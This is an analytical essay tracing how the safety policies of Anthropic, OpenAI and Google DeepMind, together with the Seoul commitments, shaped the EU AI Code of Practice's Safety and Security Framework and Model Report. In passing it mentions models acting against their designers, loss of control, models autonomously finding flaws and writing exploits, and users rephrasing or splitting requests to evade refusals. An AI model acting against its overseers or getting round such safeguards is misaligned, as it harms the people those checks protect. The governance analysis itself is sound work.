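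The framework described the critical levels in some detail but left most of the response to them for later. It did not specify which safeguards went with which level. The Carnegie Endowment singles this out as a difference from the other two policies, and Google DeepMind listed it as future work. The company aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, so much of it was still a plan when work on the Code began.

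### One dangerous model under three policies

Suppose tests show that a new model can give meaningful help to someone who has taken one introductory biology course and wants to make a known biological weapon. The help goes well beyond what a textbook or a search engine could provide.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | ASL-3, if the help substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe | High for CBRN | "Bio amateur enablement level 1", if the help significantly increases the person's ability to cause severe harm |
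| Protecting the weights | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed, states only at significant expense | Stronger security, which the security team designs and assesses | A level that the company chooses from its security scale |
| Before release | Experts attack the safeguarded model and fail to get dangerous help | Safeguards bring the score down to medium | Safeguards that the company chooses case by case |
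| If safeguards aren't ready | No deployment, and no further training without the containment measures | No deployment, but development can continue | Deployment or development on hold, or additional protocols |

All three policies cover this model and would bar the company from releasing it without extra protection, but they differ on whether the company could keep improving it. Anthropic would have to stop if its security was inadequate. OpenAI also promised to strengthen its security by the time a model reached the "high" level, but its explicit limit on development began only at the "critical" level.

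The policies differ more on a model that could help only experts, and only with known weapons. OpenAI's scale would rate it medium, and the company could release it. Neither of Google DeepMind's biosecurity levels clearly applies, because one is about non-experts and the other is about novel threats. Under Anthropic's policy, the model's treatment would depend on what counts as a substantial increase in risk, which the company had yet to work out.

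OpenAI would rate the model critical if it could help anyone, even someone without basic training, and would then have to stop improving it until safeguards lowered the score. The other two companies had no higher biological threshold in force, though Anthropic, in its early guess at ASL-4, mentioned models that could cause millions of deaths if it deployed them without safeguards.

### What the policies shared

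METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three documents in August 2024 and found eight shared elements:

- capability thresholds, based on specific ways in which a model could cause severe harm;
- protection of the weights, which gets stronger as models become more capable;
- safeguards on deployment, which also get stronger;
- conditions for halting deployment and development;
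- tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities;
- rules on when and how often to test;
- some form of accountability, such as outside oversight;
- plans for updating the policy.

Testing a model's full abilities matters because refusing to discuss weapons can make it appear less capable than it is. Someone may later find a way around the refusals, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. Testers therefore try to remove the refusals first and give the model good tools and instructions.

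METR had promoted the idea and advised both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it was not a neutral observer. But it quoted the policies at length, and the quotations support most of its list. Accountability has the weakest support, and METR called the companies' intentions "exploratory". Anthropic mentioned external audits in its early thoughts about ASL-4. OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results, but its own advisory group and leadership would decide how often. Google DeepMind said only that it would explore how to involve third parties.

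The policies also differed in which dangers they covered. Only OpenAI tracked persuasion. Google DeepMind left chemical, radiological and nuclear risks for a possible later version, although it already tested models for them. Its policy treated autonomy as a form of misuse and postponed the question of models that act against people. Anthropic included the danger that a model might act against its designers' intentions from the start.

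Some of what the policies shared was ordinary risk management. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divide a typical company framework into risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance, and note that the general standard ISO 31000 has the same four components. The policies' more distinctive features were thresholds that describe what a model can do, safeguards chosen in advance for each threshold, tests timed to growth in effective compute, and a promise to stop training.

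METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve policies companies had published by March 2025 contained capability thresholds. By then, the companies could have read drafts of the Code.

### Who could change the promises, and what they left out

No law required these policies, and no regulator could fine a company for breaking one. METR had designed them as a first step that worried developers could take without waiting for legislation. Governments applied some pressure, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, but that promise was also voluntary. Alaga and colleagues counted only four companies that had published one by September 2024. The fourth was Magic, which develops AI models for coding.

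Each company could also change its own commitments. At Anthropic, the board of directors had to approve changes after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish them before they took effect. A Responsible Scaling Officer reported to the board and the Trust every quarter. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR had suggested a similar exception for a developer whose less careful rivals were advancing quickly, as long as the developer admitted that its work was no longer safe.

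Any team at OpenAI could propose a change to the company's policy. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the proposal, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Decisions about risky models followed the same procedure, and the leadership could act without the advisory group. Google DeepMind promised periodic reviews but did not name a decision-maker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the company's first version on 15 October 2024, around the time work on the Code began.

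The three companies set their thresholds by what a model could do and relied on safeguards to make the remaining risk tolerable. None estimated how likely a catastrophe was or stated what probability it would accept. Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard for acceptable risk existed, so each developer set its own. They suggest that company frameworks could also use numerical thresholds that combine the likelihood of harm with its severity.

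The companies also did not commit to justifying each release to a public authority. Anthropic planned to share test results with its board and to publish them where possible, sometimes in the model card, a public document about a new model. OpenAI said it would continue to give governments access for testing, and Google DeepMind was still considering when to alert outside bodies.

The policies deliberately omitted most of the harms that concern platform regulators. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants would not have met any policy's threshold. Anthropic left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other safety work, and excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". OpenAI also dealt with bias elsewhere, but its persuasion category covered political influence. A model would score high if it could persuade people as effectively as a "country-wide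 change agent", and OpenAI thought such a model could dramatically affect elections.

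## How did company policies reach the authors of the EU code?

By the time the Code's drafters started work in October 2024, governments had already put many of the ideas in company policies into international documents, and the AI Act required the Code to take such documents into account. The drafters could also have read the company policies online.

### From companies to governments

The British government was the first to act, encouraging leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI safety summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 27 October it issued a guide to what those policies might contain. The guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), lists nine processes, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". A developer that followed this process would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and prepare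 to pause development or deployment if the safeguards weren't in place. It would also inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before deploying the model.

Most of this had appeared about a month earlier in METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy. British officials presented their paper as a snapshot of practices that some developers had already adopted and others that academics and civil society were still discussing. They added a tool from ordinary risk management, "risk acceptance criteria", which developers could use, for example, to accept a risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable". The Code's requirement for acceptance criteria therefore need not have come from the companies, whose policies had no such general test.

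The paper also defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The AI Act was still being negotiated at the time, and its final text defines high-impact capabilities in almost the same words. This similarity suggests that the vocabulary of frontier safety had entered the Act before work on the Code began, though both texts may have taken the phrase from another source.

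Three days after the British paper, the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, even calls the G7 code an inspiration for the AI Act. But the G7 code is less likely to have passed on the companies' ideas. The EU Code's authors cited it in their second draft, along with UN and OECD reports, to check which risks were widely recognised, which doesn't help in deciding what a company should do when a model becomes dangerous.

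### What companies promised in Seoul

The most important link is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

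In that framework, a company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it had chosen them, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models were to a threshold. It would also describe the safeguards that would keep risks within the thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

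The Seoul commitments were a looser version of the conditional promise of 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their safeguards mainly to what a model could do. In Seoul, companies could also base thresholds on estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. Each company could set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

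Governments also made commitments in Seoul. The European Union joined the leaders' declaration (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government. The EU was therefore familiar with the idea before it appointed anyone to write the Code.

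Article 56(1) of the AI Act then provided a legal route for the idea to enter the Code. It says codes of practice must contribute to the proper application of the Act, "taking into account international approaches". A set of commitments by sixteen companies from several countries, announced by two governments at a summit, fits that phrase well, though one company's policy hardly would. The Code's authors explained the phrase by referring to standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standards bodies, and did not mention company policies there.

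### Who wrote the Code

According to CSIS, the AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the Code in private, but opened the process after public and political pressure. A consultation that closed in September 2024 received 427 submissions. About 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September. More than two-thirds were academics and individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% represented model providers.

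Those participants commented on the text, but thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. A survey on the first draft received 354 submissions and one on the second received 336. The AI Act had called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but they finished it more than two months late.

Nine of the thirteen were responsible for the safety chapter, published in its final version as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. One of the nine, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 rubric for grading company frameworks, so at least one author of the Code had studied those frameworks closely as an outside assessor. The claim of descent needs this kind of documented route, although it shows only that knowledge of the frameworks was available during drafting.

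### Traces in the early drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared six weeks after the opening meeting and already described both of the Code's main documents. Signatories would adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" containing their risk management policies. They would also write a "Safety and Security Report" on each model and base their decisions about developing and deploying it on that report.

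In their opening statement, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had drawn on the literature on AI governance, international approaches, EU codes such as the one on disinformation, and the expertise of working group members. They did not mention industry practice, but the draft's wording is better evidence of its sources than this list.

One passage allowed signatories to withhold information from the public if it would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The same twelve words appear in the Seoul commitments, which is too long a match to be a coincidence. The passage is about secrecy, not thresholds, but it shows that the authors worked with the Seoul text at hand. This makes it more likely that they also had Seoul in mind when they asked for a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

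Other evidence points to the companies and their advisers. The authors proposed "if-then" requirements, under which a model with capability X would need safeguards Y, and Karnofsky called the core of the company frameworks "if-then commitments". The authors also suggested gathering evidence at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the interval in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed this to a "two- to four-fold increase", a range from OpenAI's interval to Anthropic's. The authors did not explain the numbers, so the connection to the companies is an inference. Still, there is no reason for general risk management standards to define intervals by effective compute, and the Seoul commitments contain no such interval.

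The second draft also names sources other than the company frameworks. In boxes explaining their changes, the authors wrote that they had taken the term "management body" from established usage, such as Article 41 of the DSA. They wrote that their "primary goal" in the steps of identifying, analysing and evaluating risk was to follow existing risk management standards. For larger companies' internal oversight, they cited a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors. Because the authors named a different source on these points, a resemblance between the Code and the company frameworks is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

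### Who acknowledges the debt?

In December 2024, the second draft added "industry best practice" and the experience of providers to its list of influences, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept both. This acknowledgement is valuable because it comes from the people who wrote the text, but it is vague. "Industry best practice" could mean responsible scaling policies or multi-factor authentication. The authors also added the acknowledgement only after the framework and the report were in place, so it may partly reflect what they had since heard from companies.

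Under the second draft of the Code, signatories would keep their EU Frameworks up to date by taking into account "other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available". No company had yet written a framework under the Code, so the policies available to consult were essentially the existing company frameworks. The authors evidently regarded company frameworks and EU Frameworks as the same kind of document.

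Anthropic went further in July 2025, when it announced that it intended to sign and wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". The company had no part in writing the Code or in the final decisions, and had an obvious interest in presenting its own policy as the basis of European law. Its statement is good evidence that the new duty looked familiar to a company that had to comply with it, but weaker evidence of where the authors got the idea.

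Outside researchers made the same connection during the drafting. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) treats the Code's term, "safety and security frameworks", as another name for company-led policies, like "preparedness frameworks". Pistillo, who worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found "essentially, the core elements" of those policies in the second draft. In *From Code to Compliance*, co-written with Lisa Soder, Prović (2025) says the EU Framework "mirrors" the policies of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Prović works at the AI Office, but the paper gives personal views. Prović and Soder also argue that the Code builds directly on a consensus in the British paper, the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments, and mainly gives that consensus legal weight.

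*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets passages from companies' public documents beside each safety measure in the code's third draft and documents the similarities in detail. But it uses documents current in 2025, some of which companies could have written after seeing drafts of the code, so the similarities alone don't show that company policies influenced it.

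None of these people says that the authors took a particular provision from a particular company. The route through Seoul and Article 56(1) is documented, and so is the authors' use of the Seoul text. The claim that the framework itself came by this route is an inference, but a strong one, because the Seoul companies had promised to publish a "safety framework" with thresholds and safeguards, and the first draft required one six months later.

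### Did the companies write their own rules?

A critic could see this as evidence of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Providers were only 4% of the participants, but they had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in every drafting round. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) cites only the public consultation and this workshop as the basis for that draft. CSIS suspected that the "true, unfiltered interactions" would happen in the provider workshops and make the larger meetings less relevant.

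The Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers were the Code's "main addressees" (the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). That is reasonable, since a rule about testing models is more likely to work if its drafters have talked to people who test them. Civil society groups had less access. When the chairs published the third draft, with one round of drafting left, they announced plans for extra workshops with these groups and with companies that build on others' models.

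The AI Office chose the authors partly for their independence, including an absence of financial interests. This rules out the crudest form of capture, but companies can still persuade an independent expert, especially in a field where they hold much of the practical knowledge. A better test of company influence is what happened to the provisions that companies disliked. The second draft is unusually helpful for this because the authors recorded many of the objections and how they responded.

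| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the report to the AI Office | Ahead of the decisions it covers, particularly release | By the time of release | It might imply that the company needs approval |
| Content of the report | Identical to the one used inside the company | Must include the reasoning behind the decision | It is onerous, and lawyers might start vetting research on risks |
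| Publishing the report | Required, with redactions | A system card can take its place | It is too burdensome and goes beyond the AI Act |
| Outside testing before release | Required, by the AI Office and others as appropriate | Required only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | There are too few testers, and it might amount to prior approval |

The authors attributed the objections about timing, publication and outside testing to providers, and the objection about the report's content to "some respondents". Each demand became weaker within five weeks. The second draft also excused a company from outside testing if it had searched in good faith and found no qualified tester.

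The Seoul commitments were also useful to companies on the question of outside involvement in decisions. The first draft would have required signatories to specify when a decision needed input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. The second draft required them only to disclose whether outsiders had any say, and made clear that outsiders did not need to have one. In support, the authors cited the Seoul commitments, in which companies had voluntarily promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved.

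Later versions of the Code dropped more demands. The second draft set numerical targets, such as using state-of-the-art methods for 80% of the evaluations at the highest risk tier, but the third draft dropped them all. According to Prović, the final text also replaced earlier whistleblower provisions with a reference to an existing EU directive, which probably does not protect employees in the United States. The first two drafts required every signatory to address the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but it is not among the four risks named in the final Code. The drafts do not show that companies asked for these particular changes.

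Companies did not get everything they wanted. Some respondents had argued that outside testing should be entirely voluntary, but the final Code requires it in certain circumstances. The AI Office also still receives a report on each model. Some duties became stricter between the first two drafts. The second draft required a review of the framework at least every six months instead of every year. It also set a specific standard for protecting model weights against well-resourced criminals and insiders, while the first draft had left the level of protection open.

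Most of the recorded objections were to outside scrutiny, where the company policies of 2023 and 2024 had promised least. There was little recorded resistance to the framework, and the authors mainly reported requests to clarify its scope and structure. This fits the claim that the code descends partly from company policies, since companies had little reason to fight a requirement to write a document that many of them had already promised to publish. The record also suggests that the objection about industry capture is partly right. Companies got several duties that would have opened their decisions to outsiders softened, though they did not control the text.

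The Code's approach to risk tiers moved closer to the early company frameworks during drafting. The second draft let signatories define their tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the scale of use. The final version requires them to define tiers in terms of capabilities.

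## Which parts of the Safety and Security Framework come from company policies?

Measure 1.1 of the final Code (Samwald et al.) sets out a fixed list of contents for the EU Framework. Measure 1.2 gives the rules for putting the Framework into practice, and Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office the right to read it. Measure 4.1 adds the definition of the risk tiers, and Commitment 6 covers protection against theft.

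The table lists each main element with its closest earlier counterpart. It uses company policies from 2023 and 2024, since later ones could include ideas from the Code's drafts. Where the earlier policies had nothing similar, it uses the Seoul commitments.

| What the Code requires | Closest earlier counterpart | What the Code changed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers defined by capabilities | Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's risk scales, Google DeepMind's critical levels | Tiers must be measurable |
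| At least one tier not yet reached | Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Applies to every risk with tiers |
| Safeguards named in advance for each tier | Anthropic's containment and deployment measures for each level | A high-level description is enough |
| Trigger points for lighter tests | Tests whenever effective compute grew twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind) | The company picks its triggers and justifies them |
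| Full assessment before release | OpenAI's rule against deploying a model that scored above medium | Covers all systemic risks |
| Security matched to capability | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, Google DeepMind's security scale | Insiders and non-state attackers are always in scope |
| Forecast of when models will pass the next tier | OpenAI's plan to act on forecasts of critical risk | A written estimate for every risk with tiers |
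| Justification of tiers and triggers | Seoul promise to explain the choice of thresholds | The explanation goes to a regulator |
| Account of outside influence on decisions | Seoul promise to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | The account goes to a regulator |
| Unredacted access for the AI Office within five business days | None | New |

### Tiers and their safeguards

Under Measure 4.1, each tier describes what a model can do, and the signatory must be able to measure whether a model has reached it. A tier's definition can also include estimates of risk and the model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

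Without that last condition, a framework could go out of date unnoticed. If a company had defined only tiers that its models had already reached, its policy would not specify when to strengthen its safeguards again. Anthropic's promise about ASL-4 dealt with the same problem. Ordinary risk management needs such a rule less, because the hazards it covers, such as those of a chemical plant, do not gain new abilities every few months.

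The Code requires tiers for the four risks it names. These are close to the four categories that OpenAI tracked in 2023, with "loss of control" in place of "model autonomy" and "harmful manipulation" in place of "persuasion". For any other systemic risk, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk. The Code therefore requires the companies' method only for the kinds of risk that companies had designed it for.

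The requirement that tiers be measurable goes beyond most companies' policies, which described thresholds in words. Magic and xAI, however, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, as METR noted in the December 2025 edition of its comparison. Microsoft argued in its policy that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is still developing.

Microsoft has a point, because a numerical threshold can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. But if a threshold is defined only as "meaningful uplift", a company and a regulator can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed it, which leaves the company to decide whether its own promise applies.

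The Code is less demanding about safeguards, requiring only that the EU Framework give a "high-level description" of the measures the company would have to take at each tier. Anthropic's first policy already went further for ASL-3. Google DeepMind's first policy left the choice of safeguards for later, so it would probably have fallen short even of the Code's standard.

### When to test

Measure 1.2 separates light tests from full assessments. Signatories run the light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in the EU Framework. These tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for thorough evaluations. If the results look worrying, the signatory investigates further or carries out a full assessment.

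The early company policies tied their tests mainly to time and to growth in effective compute. The Code's examples of triggers include time and training compute, but also wider user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to produce an answer) and new "affordances", such as tools. These additions make sense because a model can become more dangerous without further training if someone connects it to the internet or lets it work on a problem for longer.

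The first two drafts suggested intervals of effective compute, but the final Measure 1.2 omits them. The final wording alone is therefore much weaker evidence of company influence than the drafts are.

A full assessment is due at least before release and has four steps. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. OpenAI's 2023 policy worked in a similar way, but the stated model for the Code's steps was existing risk management standards.

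### Protecting the model from theft

The Code's approach to cybersecurity resembles company policies, although the duty to provide adequate cybersecurity already comes from Article 55(1)(d). Under Measure 6.1, a signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The signatory can then phase in protections as a model becomes more capable.

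Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had also defined security by the kinds of attacker it should withstand. However, RAND, an American research organisation, grades security in a similar way in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The Code names that report as guidance that signatories can refer to when describing their protections. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also uses RAND's levels, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Code's approach may therefore have come from RAND, from the companies or from both.

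Commitment 6 sensibly exempts models weaker than a freely downloadable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing them. The exemption also means that a company's commitment to guard a model can lapse because a competitor has released a better one for free download.

### What the Code added

For each risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory can base it on surveys or joint forecasts. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI's 2023 policy also used forecasts, but to respond to signs of danger in a model already in training, whereas the Code requires an estimate even when no such model exists.

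Companies had also given few reasons for their thresholds. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no explanation of how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had chosen theirs. Anthropic had admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". A signatory now has to justify its tiers, trigger points and forecasts in the EU Framework. An honest justification might still be mostly an admission that nobody knows where to set the threshold, but the AI Office could then ask why the company hadn't set it lower.

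The requirement to describe outside influence is weaker. As in the second draft, a signatory only has to disclose whether outsiders affect its decisions about a model and, if so, through what process.

Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office the full text of its EU Framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it. The company must confirm the first version at least two weeks before it releases the model, so the AI Office should normally have the document at least a week before the release. The Code does not require the company to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

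Companies had already published their policies, but with some details left out. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic kept a list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations. If a signatory used such a list to define its tiers, it could not redact that part of the EU Framework it gives the AI Office, though the public may see only a summary.

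By 2025, some companies had promised to inform governments about particular models. Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, and Google DeepMind planned to share information with "appropriate" authorities once a model reached a critical level. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no written requirement at OpenAI to tell any outside body that a model had crossed its threshold for unacceptable risk. The promises that companies did make did not include giving a regulator their whole policy before a release.

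### A worked example from METR

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document that developers can copy and adapt. It is written as if by an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code, then on company policies. The November 2025 edition also covers California's SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

A key marks the source of each passage. Some passages come from the specific points in Measure 1.1 or from the AI Act, some from Measure 1.1's general requirement to describe how the company assesses and reduces risk, and some from SB 53. The rest don't come directly from any of these and contain example methods, processes for the Code's later commitments, and good practice.

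These labels show how the example draws on the Code, so they aren't direct evidence that the Code draws on company policies. They are more useful for showing how much the Code leaves open. METR tells developers that the Code doesn't prescribe the example's tier definitions or the safeguards attached to them, and that they can choose others. SB 53 is looser still on this point. It requires developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but it doesn't share the Code's requirement that at least one tier be one the model hasn't reached.

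A model reaches METR's first tier for cyber offence if it could carry out damaging attacks on its own, for no more than hiring human experts would cost. METR's test for this is whether the model can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers must first try to bring out the model's full abilities.

The test covers only part of the definition, leaving out what the attacks would cost and how much damage they would do. A model that failed it might still cause great harm by carrying out simpler attacks in huge numbers. A 50% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can cheaply try again. Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomy also measured tasks in expert hours and set the pass mark at 50%.

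Once the tier has a definition, the safeguards follow in order:

1. Before development begins, the company's security must meet RAND's Security Level 3, which METR describes as enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights.
2. Before release, the company must check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities. If an unverified customer makes such a request, the company could pass it to a weaker model that hasn't reached the tier.
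3. Also before release, the company must set up automated and human monitoring for criminal use, ban offenders and possibly report them to the police.
4. Finally, it must make its "best effort" to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter what goes in and out.

The first step gives the Code's forecasts a practical use, because a company that must have its security in place before development begins has to predict which tier the finished model will reach. If it waits for the test result, the weights will already have had weaker protection for months.

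Step 4 is much weaker than METR's safeguard for chemical and biological weapons, which requires that thousands of hours of attacks fail to find a general way around the protections. An earlier edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the Code's third draft, helps to explain the difference. Many requests about hacking have both legitimate and criminal uses, and users can rephrase a harmful request or split it into innocent-looking parts. METR expected refusals and filters to miss some harmful requests, so identity checks matter more.

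That edition set the tier at attacks as sophisticated and large-scale as a nation state's operations, and it had no eight-hour test. It listed two public benchmarks, with a warning that scores on them do not clearly translate into the ability to do harm. The later version is easier to apply, but it could still mislead a company about how dangerous its model is.

In November 2025, METR added a second tier, for models that succeed half the time on challenges that take an expert 40 hours. This tier calls for RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop sophisticated state attackers, and a warning to government cybersecurity agencies before development begins. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*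 (2026). Such a model has probably passed the eight-hour tier. If that were the company's only cyber tier, its framework would no longer meet the Code's requirement to include a tier the model has not yet reached.

METR bases its tier for biological and chemical weapons on judgements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each of which had treated one of its own models as possibly dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. METR presumes that any model with similar results on the relevant benchmarks has reached this tier, unless better evidence shows otherwise. A developer that copied this passage into a document for the regulator would be defining a tier by three competitors' cautious guesses.

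The August 2025 edition has no tier for harmful manipulation and contains only a note that the developer should define a measurable one. The trigger points are more complete. They include every doubling of effective compute, the same interval as in OpenAI's 2023 policy, but METR left the justification blank. Companies have used many such intervals but have given few reasons for them.

METR warns that the safeguards in its example Framework may be inadequate for their tiers, and that the document as a whole may not comply with the Code. METR also doubts that the example is state of the art or reduces risks to an acceptable level, both of which the Code requires of a real EU Framework.

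### How eight companies' policies compared with the Code

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's measures with companies' published policies, as part of a wider review of eight companies' safety practices. It grouped the material under four headings, from identifying risks to governing them, using indicators developed by SaferAI, a research non-profit. It found policies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

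Eight outside experts received this material along with other evidence and graded the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) explains that the comparison with the Code was provided as context and that the experts did not have to grade by it. On safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Meta and xAI got a D+. These grades reflect the experts' general opinion of the policies, not the share of the Code's requirements that each company met.

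The comparison also summarizes Measure 4.1 incompletely, mentioning "clear and measurable thresholds" but omitting the requirements to define tiers by capabilities and to include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. All five policies date from April to September 2025, after the Code's third draft appeared, so their similarities to the Code can't show which influenced the other. The gaps are more informative because they show what the Code requires that companies had not yet done on their own.

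The widest gap was that three companies had no public framework. None of the three had signed the Code, so none had committed to writing one. The other five were weakest on measurable thresholds linked to safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had linked thresholds to safeguards, but most of the thresholds were qualitative, and the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between them and particular tests. Anthropic had also defined thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards but had not yet defined those safeguards.

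xAI had the opposite problem. It set numerical limits, but no particular safeguards depended on them. Its model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half of the time on a test called MASK. Neither limit would work as a tier under Measure 4.1. The first depends on how often the model refuses, so a model that knew how to make a weapon could pass by declining to explain. The second measures a propensity, which the Code allows only as an addition to capabilities.

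Manipulation was another large gap. Of the five companies with a framework, only Google DeepMind had a threshold for it. The company called this threshold exploratory and published it two months after the final Code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic had considered the dangers of highly persuasive models and decided they were "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. OpenAI's 2025 policy no longer listed persuasion among its tracked risks. Signatories could not cover manipulation simply by submitting their existing policies as EU Frameworks.

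The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes many companies as partly aligned with standards such as the Code but uneven in depth and detail. The institute concluded that company practice remained below the Code's standard, and that the weak points included thresholds, independent oversight and clear triggers for safeguards. The institute also campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so it is not a neutral observer, but its tables describe each policy in enough detail for readers to check most of these findings.

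The July 2026 edition, based on evidence up to 3 June, reports that the five companies had published fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. The Future of Life Institute also graded Mistral AI for the first time, gave it an F for safety frameworks and urged it to publish one. Mistral has signed the Code, but the lack of a published framework doesn't prove that it has broken its commitment, because a signatory can give the AI Office a framework without publishing it.

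### Specific precedents and general likenesses

Capability tiers with safeguards set in advance have the clearest precedent in company policies. The rule about a tier not yet reached has a precedent only in Anthropic's policy. Trigger points also have a specific precedent, though mainly because the drafts repeated the companies' intervals. The security provisions have specific precedents in both company policies and RAND's work, but the underlying duty comes from the AI Act.

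The full assessment before release and the requirement to have a written risk policy resemble company practice only in a general way. The Digital Services Act had already required very large platforms to have such a policy. Only one company plan resembles the required forecasts, which go well beyond it. The duties to explain thresholds and outside influence are closer to what companies promised in Seoul than to any company's own policy. Giving the AI Office unredacted access has no company precedent.

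Company policies therefore supplied most of the EU Framework's distinctive design, but much less of what a regulator needs to check it. A company that copied its 2023 policy into an EU Framework would have had many of the right headings, but would still have had to make its tiers measurable, justify them and estimate when its models would pass the next one.

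## Where does the Safety and Security Model Report come from?

An EU Framework contains a company's general rules for handling systemic risk. In a Model Report, the company applies those rules to a particular model and explains why it considers the model safe enough to release. In Commitment 7 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out the report's contents, and Measures 7.6 and 7.7 cover updates and delivery.

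### What goes into the report

Under Measure 7.1, a signatory must describe the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and training, the versions it will release, and how it expects people to use them, including any use to develop, oversee or test other models. The signatory must also specify how it wants the model to behave: the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

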